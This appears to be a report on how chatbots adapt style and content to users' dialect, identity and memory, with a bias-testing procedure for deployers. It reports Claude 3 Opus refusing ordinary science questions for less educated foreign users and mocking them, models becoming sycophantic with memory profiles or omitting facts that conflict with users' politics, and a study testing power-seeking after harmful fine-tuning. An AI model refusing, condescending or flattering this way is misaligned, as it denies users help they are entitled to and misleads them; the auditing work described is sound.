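Users may enjoy a chatbot that talks as they do, or they may feel mocked. Basoah and colleagues tested this with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and were then asked about details that were hard to notice, such as the color of a woman's watch. For each question, they saw the opening words of an "agent's" answer and chose whether to use that answer or work it out themselves. One agent used standard American English and the other used the participant's own variety. Participants never saw the answers themselves, so they could judge the agents only by their wording.

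The table covers the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized the variety the agent was meant to use. Positive values of d favor the standard English agent, and asterisks mark p < 0.05.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
| Lack of frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
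| Sense of social presence | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Overall preference | 0.44* | 0.01 |

Speakers of African American English clearly preferred the standard English agent, but they relied on it only slightly more. Queer slang speakers had no overall preference. They found the slang-using agent more frustrating but felt more connected to it. The abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the difference was not significant for queer slang speakers (p = 0.09).

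The averages don't show how strongly some participants liked or disliked the agent's style. One participant wrote "I enjoy being called diva!", while another thought the agent was "making a mockery" of LGBT people. A speaker of African American English said the agent's use of the dialect sounded "like a joke", while another said its answers "felt more like me talking".

Some of the dislike may be due to the phrases themselves. GPT-4 translated them into African American English, and the people who checked the translations were not required to speak it. The translation sometimes changed how confident an answer sounded. For example, "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's". Such changes could explain part of the small gap in reliance. The queer slang versions changed only the greeting and kept the hedge.

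The participants also never wrote to the agent in dialect. It adapted to their group, much as people do when they use elderspeak, rather than to anything the participants had said. Someone who writes in African American English and gets a reply with a little of it might feel differently.

Plainer language is probably the most useful form of accommodation, but the studies of style gaps haven't measured its benefit. Van Koevering and Field didn't test whether anyone understood the more readable emails better or wanted them that way. An easier answer helps a customer who wants to return a laptop, as long as it keeps the warning about files. A job applicant, though, needs text that works for the employer who will read it.

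### What does fairness require?

People who agree about this evidence can still disagree about whether a chatbot should answer everyone in the same style, use the style each person asks for, or make its answers equally useful to everyone, even if the styles differ.

Van Koevering and Field give two versions of a request for a cover letter to support a UK tourist visa application. One simply orders the chatbot to write it. The other begins "Could you possibly help us out" and adds "if it's not too much trouble". Suppose that both users also ask for a formal letter, and the user who hedged gets a chattier one. This fails all three standards, but they require different fixes.

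**The same style for everyone** means that both users get the same formal letter. This is easy to test and requires no information about either user. But somebody has to choose the style, and it will suit some people better than others. A British participant in the post-editing study who had to change "realize" to "realise" had extra work because the default suits Americans. A strict version of this standard would also stop the chatbot from returning a user's friendliness when it hands over the letter, and would rule out the more formal greetings that some library chatbots gave to professors. An applicant who reads little English might not be able to check a formal letter before signing it.

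One standard is to give each person the style they ask for. Here, the letter should be formal because the request says "formal", and the hedges in the request are only politeness. This standard also allows for differences within groups. In exploratory results from Baumler and colleagues, some non-White participants wanted their writing to convey their race or ethnicity and others wanted to mask it, so no guess based on their group could have suited them all.

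But many people don't ask for a style. If neither user had asked for a formal letter, the one who knew what visa officers expect could have made it formal, and the other would have got a worse letter. Van Koevering and Field object to telling people to write more directly, because hedging is largely unconscious and the advice puts the burden on the user. People may also ask for a style without knowing its drawbacks, such as the additional factual errors that come with a warm chatbot.

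**Equal usefulness** allows the two letters to differ in spelling or sentence length as long as they serve both applicants equally well with the visa officer. This standard is closest to what the applicants care about, but it is the hardest to apply because the deployer rarely learns what happened to a letter, and a letter's usefulness depends partly on the reader's prejudices. If officers look down on Indian English, the most useful letter is one without it, even if the applicant would rather sound like themselves. Two equally bad letters would also meet this standard, so it needs a minimum quality requirement.

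Van Koevering and Field propose that models learn to write for a document's audience instead of reacting to the register of the request. They note that models already seem to do this with politeness. The proposal works well for the visa letter, because the reader is a visa officer whoever asks for it. It gives less guidance when the user is the audience, as with the laptop, because the chatbot has to know what that person can follow and would like to read.

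So far, a difference in style has counted as unfair if it leaves one group worse off and its members didn't choose it. This definition combines two goals: being equally useful to every group and respecting what people ask for. The goals can conflict when somebody asks for a style that will hurt them, such as a chatty visa letter. Refusing would be paternalistic, a danger that Van Koevering and Field also see in systems that automatically standardize people's requests or answers. Writing the letter without comment would leave an applicant who doesn't know the conventions worse off than one who does. The chatbot can avoid both problems by writing the chatty letter and telling the applicant that visa officers may expect a formal one.

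## How does this compare with bias from personalized content?

Some of the gaps researchers have measured in what chatbots tell different users are much larger than the gaps in style. Gaps in content are also easier to judge when a question has a right answer, because a tester can see which user got a wrong one.

### Exam questions with a user's biography

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and ran every combination four times on three models from early 2024. In one test, paired biographies differed in education but had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

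| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama's score fell whichever biography it was given, and it was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Biographies in general seem to have hurt its performance, so its results provide little evidence about bias against a group.

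The size of Claude's drop depended a lot on the biography. With a second set of less educated users, Claude scored about 80% for Iranians, 83% to 85% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points with this set, about equally for all three countries, so its steadiness in the first test was partly luck. With so few biographies per group, a tester can't tell how much of a drop is due to the group and how much to the details of a particular biography.

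Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. Low education alone therefore didn't raise the refusal rate. The refused topics included nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks, and Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so the accuracy scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers. The consequences can differ, since a user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

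In the study, 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users contained condescending, patronizing or mocking language, compared with under 1% for more educated users. The 43.7% is most likely a share of refusals rather than of all responses, because the researchers describe looking for such language in refusals. If the share was the same for foreign and American users, condescension affected about 4.8% of questions from less educated foreign users (43.7% of the 10.9% that were refused) and 1.3% from less educated Americans. Those rates are still far too high, though well below 43.7%.

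The biographies probably exaggerate the problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had GPT-4 write several of them by asking for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and they acknowledge that models tend to produce caricatures. A customer's stored profile would rarely read like these biographies. One of Claude's replies also included a stage direction about speaking "in simple, broken English", which suggests that it sometimes treated the biography as a role to play.

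### Real conversations before the question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The conversations came from PRISM, a public collection that also records the participants' demographics. They placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or name a salary.

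In some of the five areas, the models' answers differed significantly between women and men, or between Black and White users, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a significant result on about 5% of them. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, although the rules don't depend on gender. They also recommended seeing a doctor less often to older people than to younger people with the same symptoms.

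These percentages show how many answers shifted, but not how far. With thousands of conversations per question, even a small change in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. They checked whether the answers were consistent across groups, but not whether they were correct.

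The title of Kearney and colleagues' paper attributes the differences to how people talk, but the study's design can't fully support that, because the conversations also differ in topic and some users may state their identity outright. The study controlled for whether participants had been told to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for what they actually discussed. Neplenbroek and colleagues' work on earlier conversations suggests that topic alone could shift the answers. Race is also confounded with geography, since the vast majority of Black participants came from Africa. A difference between Black and White users in this data may be a difference between, say, Kenyan and British users, and it may not apply to Black Americans.

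The salary gaps were small, the largest being just over $400, or 0.7% of a $60,000 salary. Both models suggested less to most non-White groups than to White users, and Llama 3 suggested slightly more to women than to men. By contrast, FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment by Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues in which five models, including a version of Llama, suggested lower salaries to women. The direction of a gap can evidently depend on the model, the question and how the model learns the user's gender, so a deployer can't safely rely on someone else's test results. A later study found little difference between groups when the cue to the user's group was the dialogue history.

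### Memory and agreement with the user

Memory can change advice without any demographic cue. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

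The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile made from that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
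| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, even though it can't have contained more information. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the facts about the user. A shop that tells its chatbot to "use what you know about this customer" could therefore get more flattery as well as more relevant answers. The results for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, show that this isn't inevitable.

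Some models also became more agreeable after long synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user (by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini). According to Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggested that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and the students' gender or politics, but 38 people are too few to rule one out. A gap between groups could also arise because one group uses memory more. Suppose 70% of younger customers and 30% of older ones leave it on. If having a profile raises the rate of wrongly approving advice by 45 percentage points, the rate would be 18 points higher for younger customers (0.4 × 45), even though the model treats everyone with a profile alike.

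Models can bias their answers to political questions by leaving things out. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study of 21 models, all of which shifted their answers toward the side the user claimed to support. The answers weren't factually wrong, but they omitted facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view.

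### Financial advice

Investment advice rarely has a single right answer, but its effects are easy to express in money. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) changed "man" to "woman" in otherwise identical requests to 33 models. On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into stock funds. The gap shrank when the request gave more information about the investor, but it didn't disappear.

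Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, separated the effect of the word "woman" from the effect of what women write. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then took the 83% that didn't reveal the writer's gender and put "I am a man" or "I am a woman" in front at random. GPT-5.2 answered these requests for simulated people, and a regression compared people of similar age, income and employment:

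gap in stock share = effect of a woman having written the request + effect of the label "woman" = −0.96 − 0.54 = −1.50 percentage points

About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the requests themselves. Men mentioned stocks more often, while women mentioned debt and safe accounts more often, so some of this difference may be good advice for different concerns. The gender label's effect is harder to defend because the rest of the request was the same. Hiding the user's stated gender from the model would remove only the remaining third of the gap. Labels for race had no clear effect, though Choukhmane and colleagues warn that names or dialect might still have one, since safety training may target explicit statements like "I am Black".

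On savings of $100,000, the label would move $540 out of stock funds, a shift of 0.54 percentage points. No user could notice this, because GPT-5.2's recommended stock share varies far more when the same person repeats a request, with a typical standard deviation of 6.5 points over five repeats. By a rough calculation, a tester would need about 2,300 answers with each label for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

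Small differences can still add up if people follow the advice for decades. In a simulation that used the original requests without added labels, advice given to women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, or about $60,000. That figure reflects both what women asked and how the model responded, and it assumes people follow the chatbot's advice every year.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports far larger gaps for an older model, GPT-4o. The study covers 31,734 answers to invented Indian users who differed in attributes such as gender, caste, education and age. For each user, GPT-4o gave advice and, without being told how much money the person had, estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice.

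| Average total resources (rupees) | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 99,300 (60.1%) |
| After the advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 123,300 (46.8%) |

Most of the gap after the advice came from GPT-4o's assumption that women started out poorer, which accounts for 99,300 of the 123,300 rupees. In percentage terms, women's resources grew faster than men's (59% against 46%). Very large estimates for older people also inflate the averages. GPT-4o assumed wealth of about 699,000 rupees at age 70 but 14,000 at age 25. The median after the advice was 100,000 rupees for women and 120,000 for men, a gap of 20%, compared with 46.8% for the averages.

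When the request also named the user's home district, the gap after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the request includes where someone lives. But in Mahajan's tables, the users with a named district were all young, while those in the main comparison ranged from 18 to 70. The gender gap grew with age, so leaving out older users could have produced much of the drop. A fair test would compare users of the same age with and without a named district.

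Caste had a separate effect. GPT-4o's estimates were 114,000 rupees lower on average for people from the officially recognized Scheduled Castes than for those from the "General" category. People whose caste was not stated got about the same estimates as the General category, so GPT-4o's default user was relatively privileged.

The advice itself also differed. According to an LLM judge, men more often got suggestions about investing and starting a business, and women about cautious saving and community support. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) quotes a pair of answers that advise the man to start a monthly plan in a mutual fund and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. But answers averaged 348 words for women and 349 for men, so a deployer that monitored only length would have missed this difference.

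Mahajan also cites low similarity between the wording of answers given to women and those given to men (0.44 on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions). That number can't be interpreted, because each invented user got only one answer.

### The two kinds of bias side by side

| | Personalized content | Stylistic adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer to check against? | Yes for science questions and benefit rules, but usually not for investments or politics | Rarely, because the best style depends on the reader and the purpose |
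| How large are the measured gaps? | Up to 26 points of accuracy for Claude 3 Opus and under 1 point for GPT-4 in the same test; 1.5 points of stock share for GPT-5.2 | About 52 to 48 in paired comparisons when only the name changes; about 0.35 grade levels in emails when the wording changes |
| Can the user see it? | A refusal is visible, but a missing option or a lower number is not | The tone is visible, but not the tone that other users get |
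| Who can justify a difference? | Someone who knows the subject, by pointing to facts that bear on the question | Mainly the user, by asking for that style |
| How great is the legal exposure? | Probably greater, especially for jobs, credit, benefits and health | Probably smaller, unless the style insults people or keeps them from using the service |
| What must monitoring record? | Facts, amounts, recommendations and refusals, along with the relevant facts the user gave | Length, reading level, hedging and tone, along with any style the user chose |

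The sizes in the table aren't on a common scale, and most of the content studies used stronger cues than the style studies. A biography that describes someone as uneducated gives a model far more information than a first name does. Nobody has yet given one model the same cues and measured both kinds of gap in the same answers, so it is too early to say that content is generally more sensitive than style.

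Justifying a difference in content requires knowledge of the subject. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that the need for medical attention didn't depend on the user's demographics, so any difference between groups in those answers was suspect. Age and income can justify different investment advice. Gender is a weaker reason because it is at best a rough guide to how much risk a person wants to take.

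The legal row is a judgment, since none of these studies tested a legal claim. Many countries forbid businesses to treat customers worse because of their sex or race, and it is easier to show that a customer was wrongly told they didn't qualify for a benefit than that an email was slightly too simple. The rules also vary with the type of deployer. The blog SmarterArticles reports a warning from the investment company Vanguard that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the rules for human financial advisers. The law may treat a bank that offers advice through its own chatbot differently.

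### Where style and content meet

Claude 3 Opus condescended to users and refused to answer them in the same responses. One began "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" In another, quoted in the first version of Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara's (2024) paper, Claude politely declined to answer because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and added that it didn't want to mislead the user.

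In both replies, the chatbot fails to answer a science question and tells the user, more or less openly, that it is too hard for them. A deployer who checks only tone might pass the second reply, which is apologetic and carefully hedged. One who counts only refusals would record both replies as the same failure and miss the mockery in the first.

Simplified wording can also accompany different advice. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) describe an early experiment in which they requested financial advice from GPT-4 for people in stereotypically female or male professions, without stating their gender. Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, in *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, report that people in "feminine" professions got less risky recommendations in simpler and more patronizing language. If a deployer fixed only the tone, these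 users would still get the more cautious recommendations. Changing the tone can also introduce new errors, as the experiments with warmth suggest.

A user's writing can affect the style and quality of an answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took writing requests that real users had made in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They varied the level separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). They then gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models.

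The answers hardly ever copied the requests' spelling and grammar mistakes, but requests with weaker organization or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. Answers to less fluent requests were also worse overall, even though the LLM judge was given a clean translation of what the user wanted. On a four-level scale, each one-level improvement in one aspect of a request went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points, out of 5, in the answer's quality. Going from the lowest to the highest level could therefore mean a rise of up to 0.42 points, about twice the gain that Zhou and colleagues associate with a model ten times as large.

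Some of this gap may not be due to fluency. A translation that scores low on content develops its ideas less fully, so it may give the model less information. People gave the translations a good rating for preserving the original meaning, 4.13 out of 5, but some may have lost details. The judge's ratings also matched people's only moderately (a correlation of 0.55), and no actual learners of English wrote the requests. Still, the result should concern any deployer whose customers write in a second language, because counting spelling and grammar mistakes in the chatbot's answers would have revealed almost none of the difference in quality.

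## How should a deployer test for style bias before launch?

Suppose the electronics shop is about to launch a chatbot that receives each customer's name, keeps notes from earlier chats and has instructions to match the customer's tone. The shop first wants to know whether these features will cause any group of customers to get worse answers. The table gives an eight-step procedure for testing this. Some steps rest on published findings and others on statistical theory or argument.

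| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose several cues | Published findings that results change with the cue, though mostly for content |
| 2. Sample real requests | Published practice |
| 3. Deliver the cues through the product itself | Published findings that the same model answers differently inside a product |
| 4. Generate several answers at the launch settings | Statistical theory |
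| 5. Score style and content separately | Argument from cases where one hid the other |
| 6. Check the judge against people from the groups concerned | Published findings that judges and people often disagree |
| 7. Repeat the test with adaptation off | Argument |
| 8. Test each gap against a limit set in advance | Statistical theory for the test, judgment for the limit |

### Choosing the cues

Many bias tests use a single cue, often a name. A tester who compares Ashley with Anthony assumes that the result also holds for customers who reveal their gender in other ways. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for race and gender in GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

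They started with 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights, which Kearney and colleagues had compiled, and expanded them to about 14,400 by varying the cities, jobs and phrasing. They then signaled the user's group in four ways:

- **Names.** A memory line gave a first name, as in "User name is Tyrone". The names came from three separate lists.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
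- **Dialogue history.** An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group came before the request.
- **Explicit labels.** A memory line stated the group, as in "User is a Black male".

For each request, the researchers measured how much adding a cue shifted the model's answer. If a model recommends seeing a doctor 60% of the time without a cue and 55% of the time when the cue is the name Tyrone, the shift is −5 percentage points. Two cues for the same group should cause similar shifts across the requests, so their shifts should correlate strongly, while shifts for different groups should correlate less.

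| Shifts compared (race) | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialogue history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the user's group did. On the same legal questions, for example, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favorable answers than White users when given some cues and less favorable answers when given others.

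The models could have treated Black and White users differently despite the 0.98 correlation, because a correlation ignores a constant gap. If a model suggested $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1. The difference between 0.98 and 0.66 is also partly due to format. Black and White names appear in the same memory line, so any effect of the line itself is common to both groups, whereas translating a request into dialect changes the request. The reversals are stronger evidence against relying on one cue, because they concern the gap itself.

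Tonneau and colleagues give two reasons why different cues produce different results. One is that the model recognizes some cues much more easily than others. When they made Llama guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from explicit labels, 14.8% from dialect, 5% to 12% from names, and at most 1.7% from dialogue history. When it was wrong, it nearly always guessed White. So if a test with names finds no gap, the model may have missed the cue.

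The other reason is that cues signal group membership but also change other features of the prompt, such as its grade level. Dialogue histories raised the grade level by about 5, while dialect lowered it by 0.65. On health questions, Llama recommended seeing a doctor 1.3 percentage points less often for each extra grade. Five grades would therefore lower the rate by about 6.5 points, slightly more than the 5.9-point rise when Llama guessed that the user was Black. Even a memory line with a name raised the grade level by more than 1, probably because the line has no full stop and the formula counted it as part of the next sentence.

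The researchers recommend that testers use cues that real users give, use several of them, and control for anything else that varies with the cue. The shop would therefore test names, stored notes and the customer's own wording, since few people state their race when asking about a laptop. To control for other differences, it could keep the format of the notes identical for every group, match earlier chats by topic, and record the reading level of each prompt.

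The study allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as answers, so it could not measure tone, length or reading level, and its correlations may not apply to style at all. The case for using several cues in a style test therefore rests partly on analogy. The experiment on workplace requests also supports it, since wording changed the style but sign-off names did not.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models, using about 10.5 million answers, and found that the cues mostly agreed. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the study correlated the answers themselves instead of the shifts in them, and a serious symptom is more likely than a trivial one to get a "yes" whatever the cue. The choice of cue still affected which groups appeared to be treated differently, and explicit cues tended to produce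 larger differences than subtle ones.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when it had no cue about the user's gender. It answered "no" to everyone when users stated their gender, "yes" only to men when users gave a name, and "yes" to everyone when the cue was a real earlier conversation. Three testers who each used a different cue could therefore have reported three different results, and only the one using names would have found a gender gap.

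### Running the test inside the product

The requests should come from real customers, for example from a pilot or old customer-service emails. Like Eloundou and colleagues, the shop should look at common tasks separately as well as at a random sample, because an overall average can hide a problem with one task. Those researchers also removed personal information before analysis, and human raters saw only public chats. The shop might draw 500 ordinary requests and keep rare but risky ones, such as questions about a swollen battery, in a separate set so that the average still describes ordinary use.

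Varying the wording of a request takes more work than swapping names. One option is to rewrite each request in two styles, as Van Koevering and Field did, and ask people whether both versions still request the same thing. They checked only requests under 500 characters, so they didn't examine the longest ones, where a rewrite has the most room to add something. They also excluded one of their four raters, who had misunderstood the instructions. A safer option may be to recruit people from each group and have them all ask for the same thing in their own words. The tester would still need to check that each request contains the same facts, because a customer who forgets to mention a receipt may get a different answer for a good reason.

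Deployers should present the cue to the model the way it will arrive after launch. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs, with no user history. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the APIs but only 35% of the time in users' accounts.

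That study measured how varied the answers were, not whether they were fair. It also can't show which part of the product caused the difference, since an account can differ from a direct query in its system prompt, memory and other features. The second limitation hardly matters to a deployer, because customers will get all of those features together. Simulated users are only a partial substitute for real accounts. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the models a written profile of an invented user, the answers tended to vary even more than those from real accounts.

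The shop should therefore create test accounts, enter the names in its real sign-up form, and leave all style settings at their defaults so that users' choices of style don't affect the comparison. If the chatbot writes its own notes, the tester should first hold a scripted chat and then read the notes it stored. If the product can't run a large test, the next best option is to query the model directly with exact copies of the product's messages. Eloundou and colleagues published the wording and order of the messages that ChatGPT used for Custom Instructions, but they say direct queries can't perfectly simulate its Memory feature.

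The model's settings must also match the launch version, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues set it to 0.2 to reduce random variation in the career advice they studied. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because it changes the behavior being tested. For example, a chatbot might open with "Hey" in 51% of its answers to one group and 49% to another. At a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely word, it could say "Hey" to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

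Reasoning settings can have an even larger effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model would seek more power or resources than its task required. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, it gave acceptable answers about 1 percentage point less often with reasoning on and 30 points less often with reasoning off. The experiment shows that a test in one mode can miss a large change in another, though it did not examine style or demographic groups. A deployer that plans to turn reasoning off to save money should test with it off.

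The tester should generate at least two answers to every version of every request. The tester can then run a null test by comparing the first set of answers for a group with the second set for the same group. The true gap is zero, so the analysis should find a significant gap only about 5% of the time. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions of his models, and 2 of them showed a significant gap on the main set of questions, as many as expected. If the shop's null tests find significant gaps much more often than that, its analysis is faulty, and any gap it finds between groups is suspect.

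### Scoring the answers

The tester can measure style with a script that calculates word count, reading level, formality and hedges per 100 words. If the chatbot drafts an email, the tester should score the draft separately from any friendly opening.

To score content, the tester needs a checklist for each request. For the laptop question, it would list the deadline, the receipt, the refund time and the warning about files, and the tester would mark each item as correct, wrong or missing. The two sets of scores are most useful together, because only the checklist can show whether a group's shorter answers leave out warnings or just small talk.

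Fixed measures can't detect differences that nobody anticipated. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of open models for library services, uses classifiers to look for them, as the study of library emails did. If a classifier can guess the user's group from an answer, the researchers check which words it relied on and judge whether the difference is legitimate. According to the paper, two answers can look the same to a classifier but differ in helpfulness, so this screening can't replace the checklist.

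An LLM judge can fill in the checklist and compare tone, but the tester should hide from it which group each answer is for. This means removing the group label and any clues in the answer itself, such as the name in "Hi Ashley". For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues filtered out text that revealed the user's gender or race.

The next step is to compare the judge's ratings with those of people, including people from the groups concerned. For each racial comparison, Eloundou and colleagues recruited equal numbers of raters from the two groups. Their judge agreed with people much better on some questions than on others, so close agreement on stereotypes is little evidence of close agreement on tone. The best judge can also vary with the group. They conclude that models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people, but for stereotypes about Hispanic users, the largest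 Llama model's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for their own GPT-4o. That difference could be partly luck, since there were only about 50 pairs of answers, but it would still be worth comparing two or three judges against the same human ratings.

About 200 rated pairs would give a more useful estimate. If the correlation in such a sample were 0.5, the true value would probably lie between 0.39 and 0.60.

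Some questions shouldn't go to an LLM judge. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a test in which four LLM judges predicted whether users were satisfied with parts of personalized research reports. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common outcome. A judge can reasonably check whether an answer mentions the receipt, but the shop should ask customers whether an answer felt condescending.

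Kaplan argues that a judge needn't be perfect, because bias that affects both sides of a comparison equally cancels out. But the bias may be unequal when comparing groups. A judge that is biased against nonstandard English, as some reward models seem to be, would mark down every answer that adopts the user's dialect, making the chatbot appear to serve speakers of that dialect worse. The tester should calculate the judge's agreement with people separately for each group's answers.

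### Isolating the effect of adaptation

A gap between groups doesn't show that the product's adaptation features caused it. The underlying model may react to the way people write even when all of those features are off. To separate the two, the tester repeats the whole test with an adaptation-off baseline and calculates:

effect of adaptation on the gap = (A − B with adaptation on) − (A − B with adaptation off)

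A and B are the two groups' average scores. The numbers below are invented examples of the average grade level of the shop's answers to two groups of customers who word their requests differently.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation on | 6.4 | 7.3 | −0.9 |
| Adaptation off | 7.2 | 7.5 | −0.3 |
| Difference | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Group A's answers are 0.9 grades simpler with the features on. The features account for 0.6 of this. The other 0.3 would remain if the shop turned them off, because it comes from the model's response to the requests themselves, which may include mirroring.

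The calculation isolates different effects depending on where the cue is. In this example the cue is in the customer's wording, so it is present in both rows. If the cue were a name in the profile and turning adaptation off removed the profile, the model would receive identical prompts from both groups in the second row. The true gap there would be zero, and the baseline would be another null test. If the name still reached the model for other purposes, such as filling in a return form, the baseline would measure the name's effect without any instruction to adapt. The shop should write down exactly what "off" removes and, if it has the resources, turn off memory, names and the instruction to match tone one at a time.

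The results should include all four averages, because the final number alone can mislead. A zero might mean that there is no gap or that there is a full grade's difference in both rows. Adaptation could also narrow a gap, for instance if the default style suits group B and the features bring group A's answers closer to what its members need.

The shop can use the same runs to check whether adaptation is worth having. In a comparison in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer that used personal memories 38.7% of the time and the answer without memory 41.9% of the time. When the prompt pushed the models to personalize aggressively, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. GPT and Claude did better with memory, while Gemini did better without it. The reported figures don't compare demographic groups. But if the shop's own customers don't prefer the adapted answers, the shop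 has little reason to accept even a small gap for the sake of the feature.

### How many requests are enough?

The necessary number of requests depends on how small a gap the shop wants to be able to detect. With each request sent in two versions, the tester calculates the gap for every pair of answers and expresses the average as Cohen's d. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, the formula that Miller gives simplifies to:

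number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 7.84 ÷ d²

Detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) takes about 31 pairs of requests, roughly as many as the career-advice study had. A small effect (d = 0.1) takes about 784 pairs, 25 times as many.

If the gaps in grade level had a standard deviation of 2 grades (an invented figure), a test would need 31 pairs to detect an average gap of one grade and 784 to detect a gap of 0.2. Detecting a difference as small as the 52.1% for simpler language in OpenAI's name test would take even more. Scoring each pair as +1, −1 or 0 for a tie gives an average gap of 0.042. The standard deviation of those scores can't exceed about 1, so a test would need up to 4,400 pairs.

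Repeating each request reduces the random part of the variation, but not the part that comes from real differences between requests. Miller's full formula separates the two:

number of requests = 7.84 × (V + R_A ÷ K + R_B ÷ K) ÷ gap²

V is the variance of the true gap from one request to the next, R_A and R_B are the random variances of single answers in the two versions, and K is the number of answers to each version. Suppose V is 1 and both random variances are 1.5, which together give the standard deviation of 2 used above. To detect a gap of 0.2 grades, the shop would then need:

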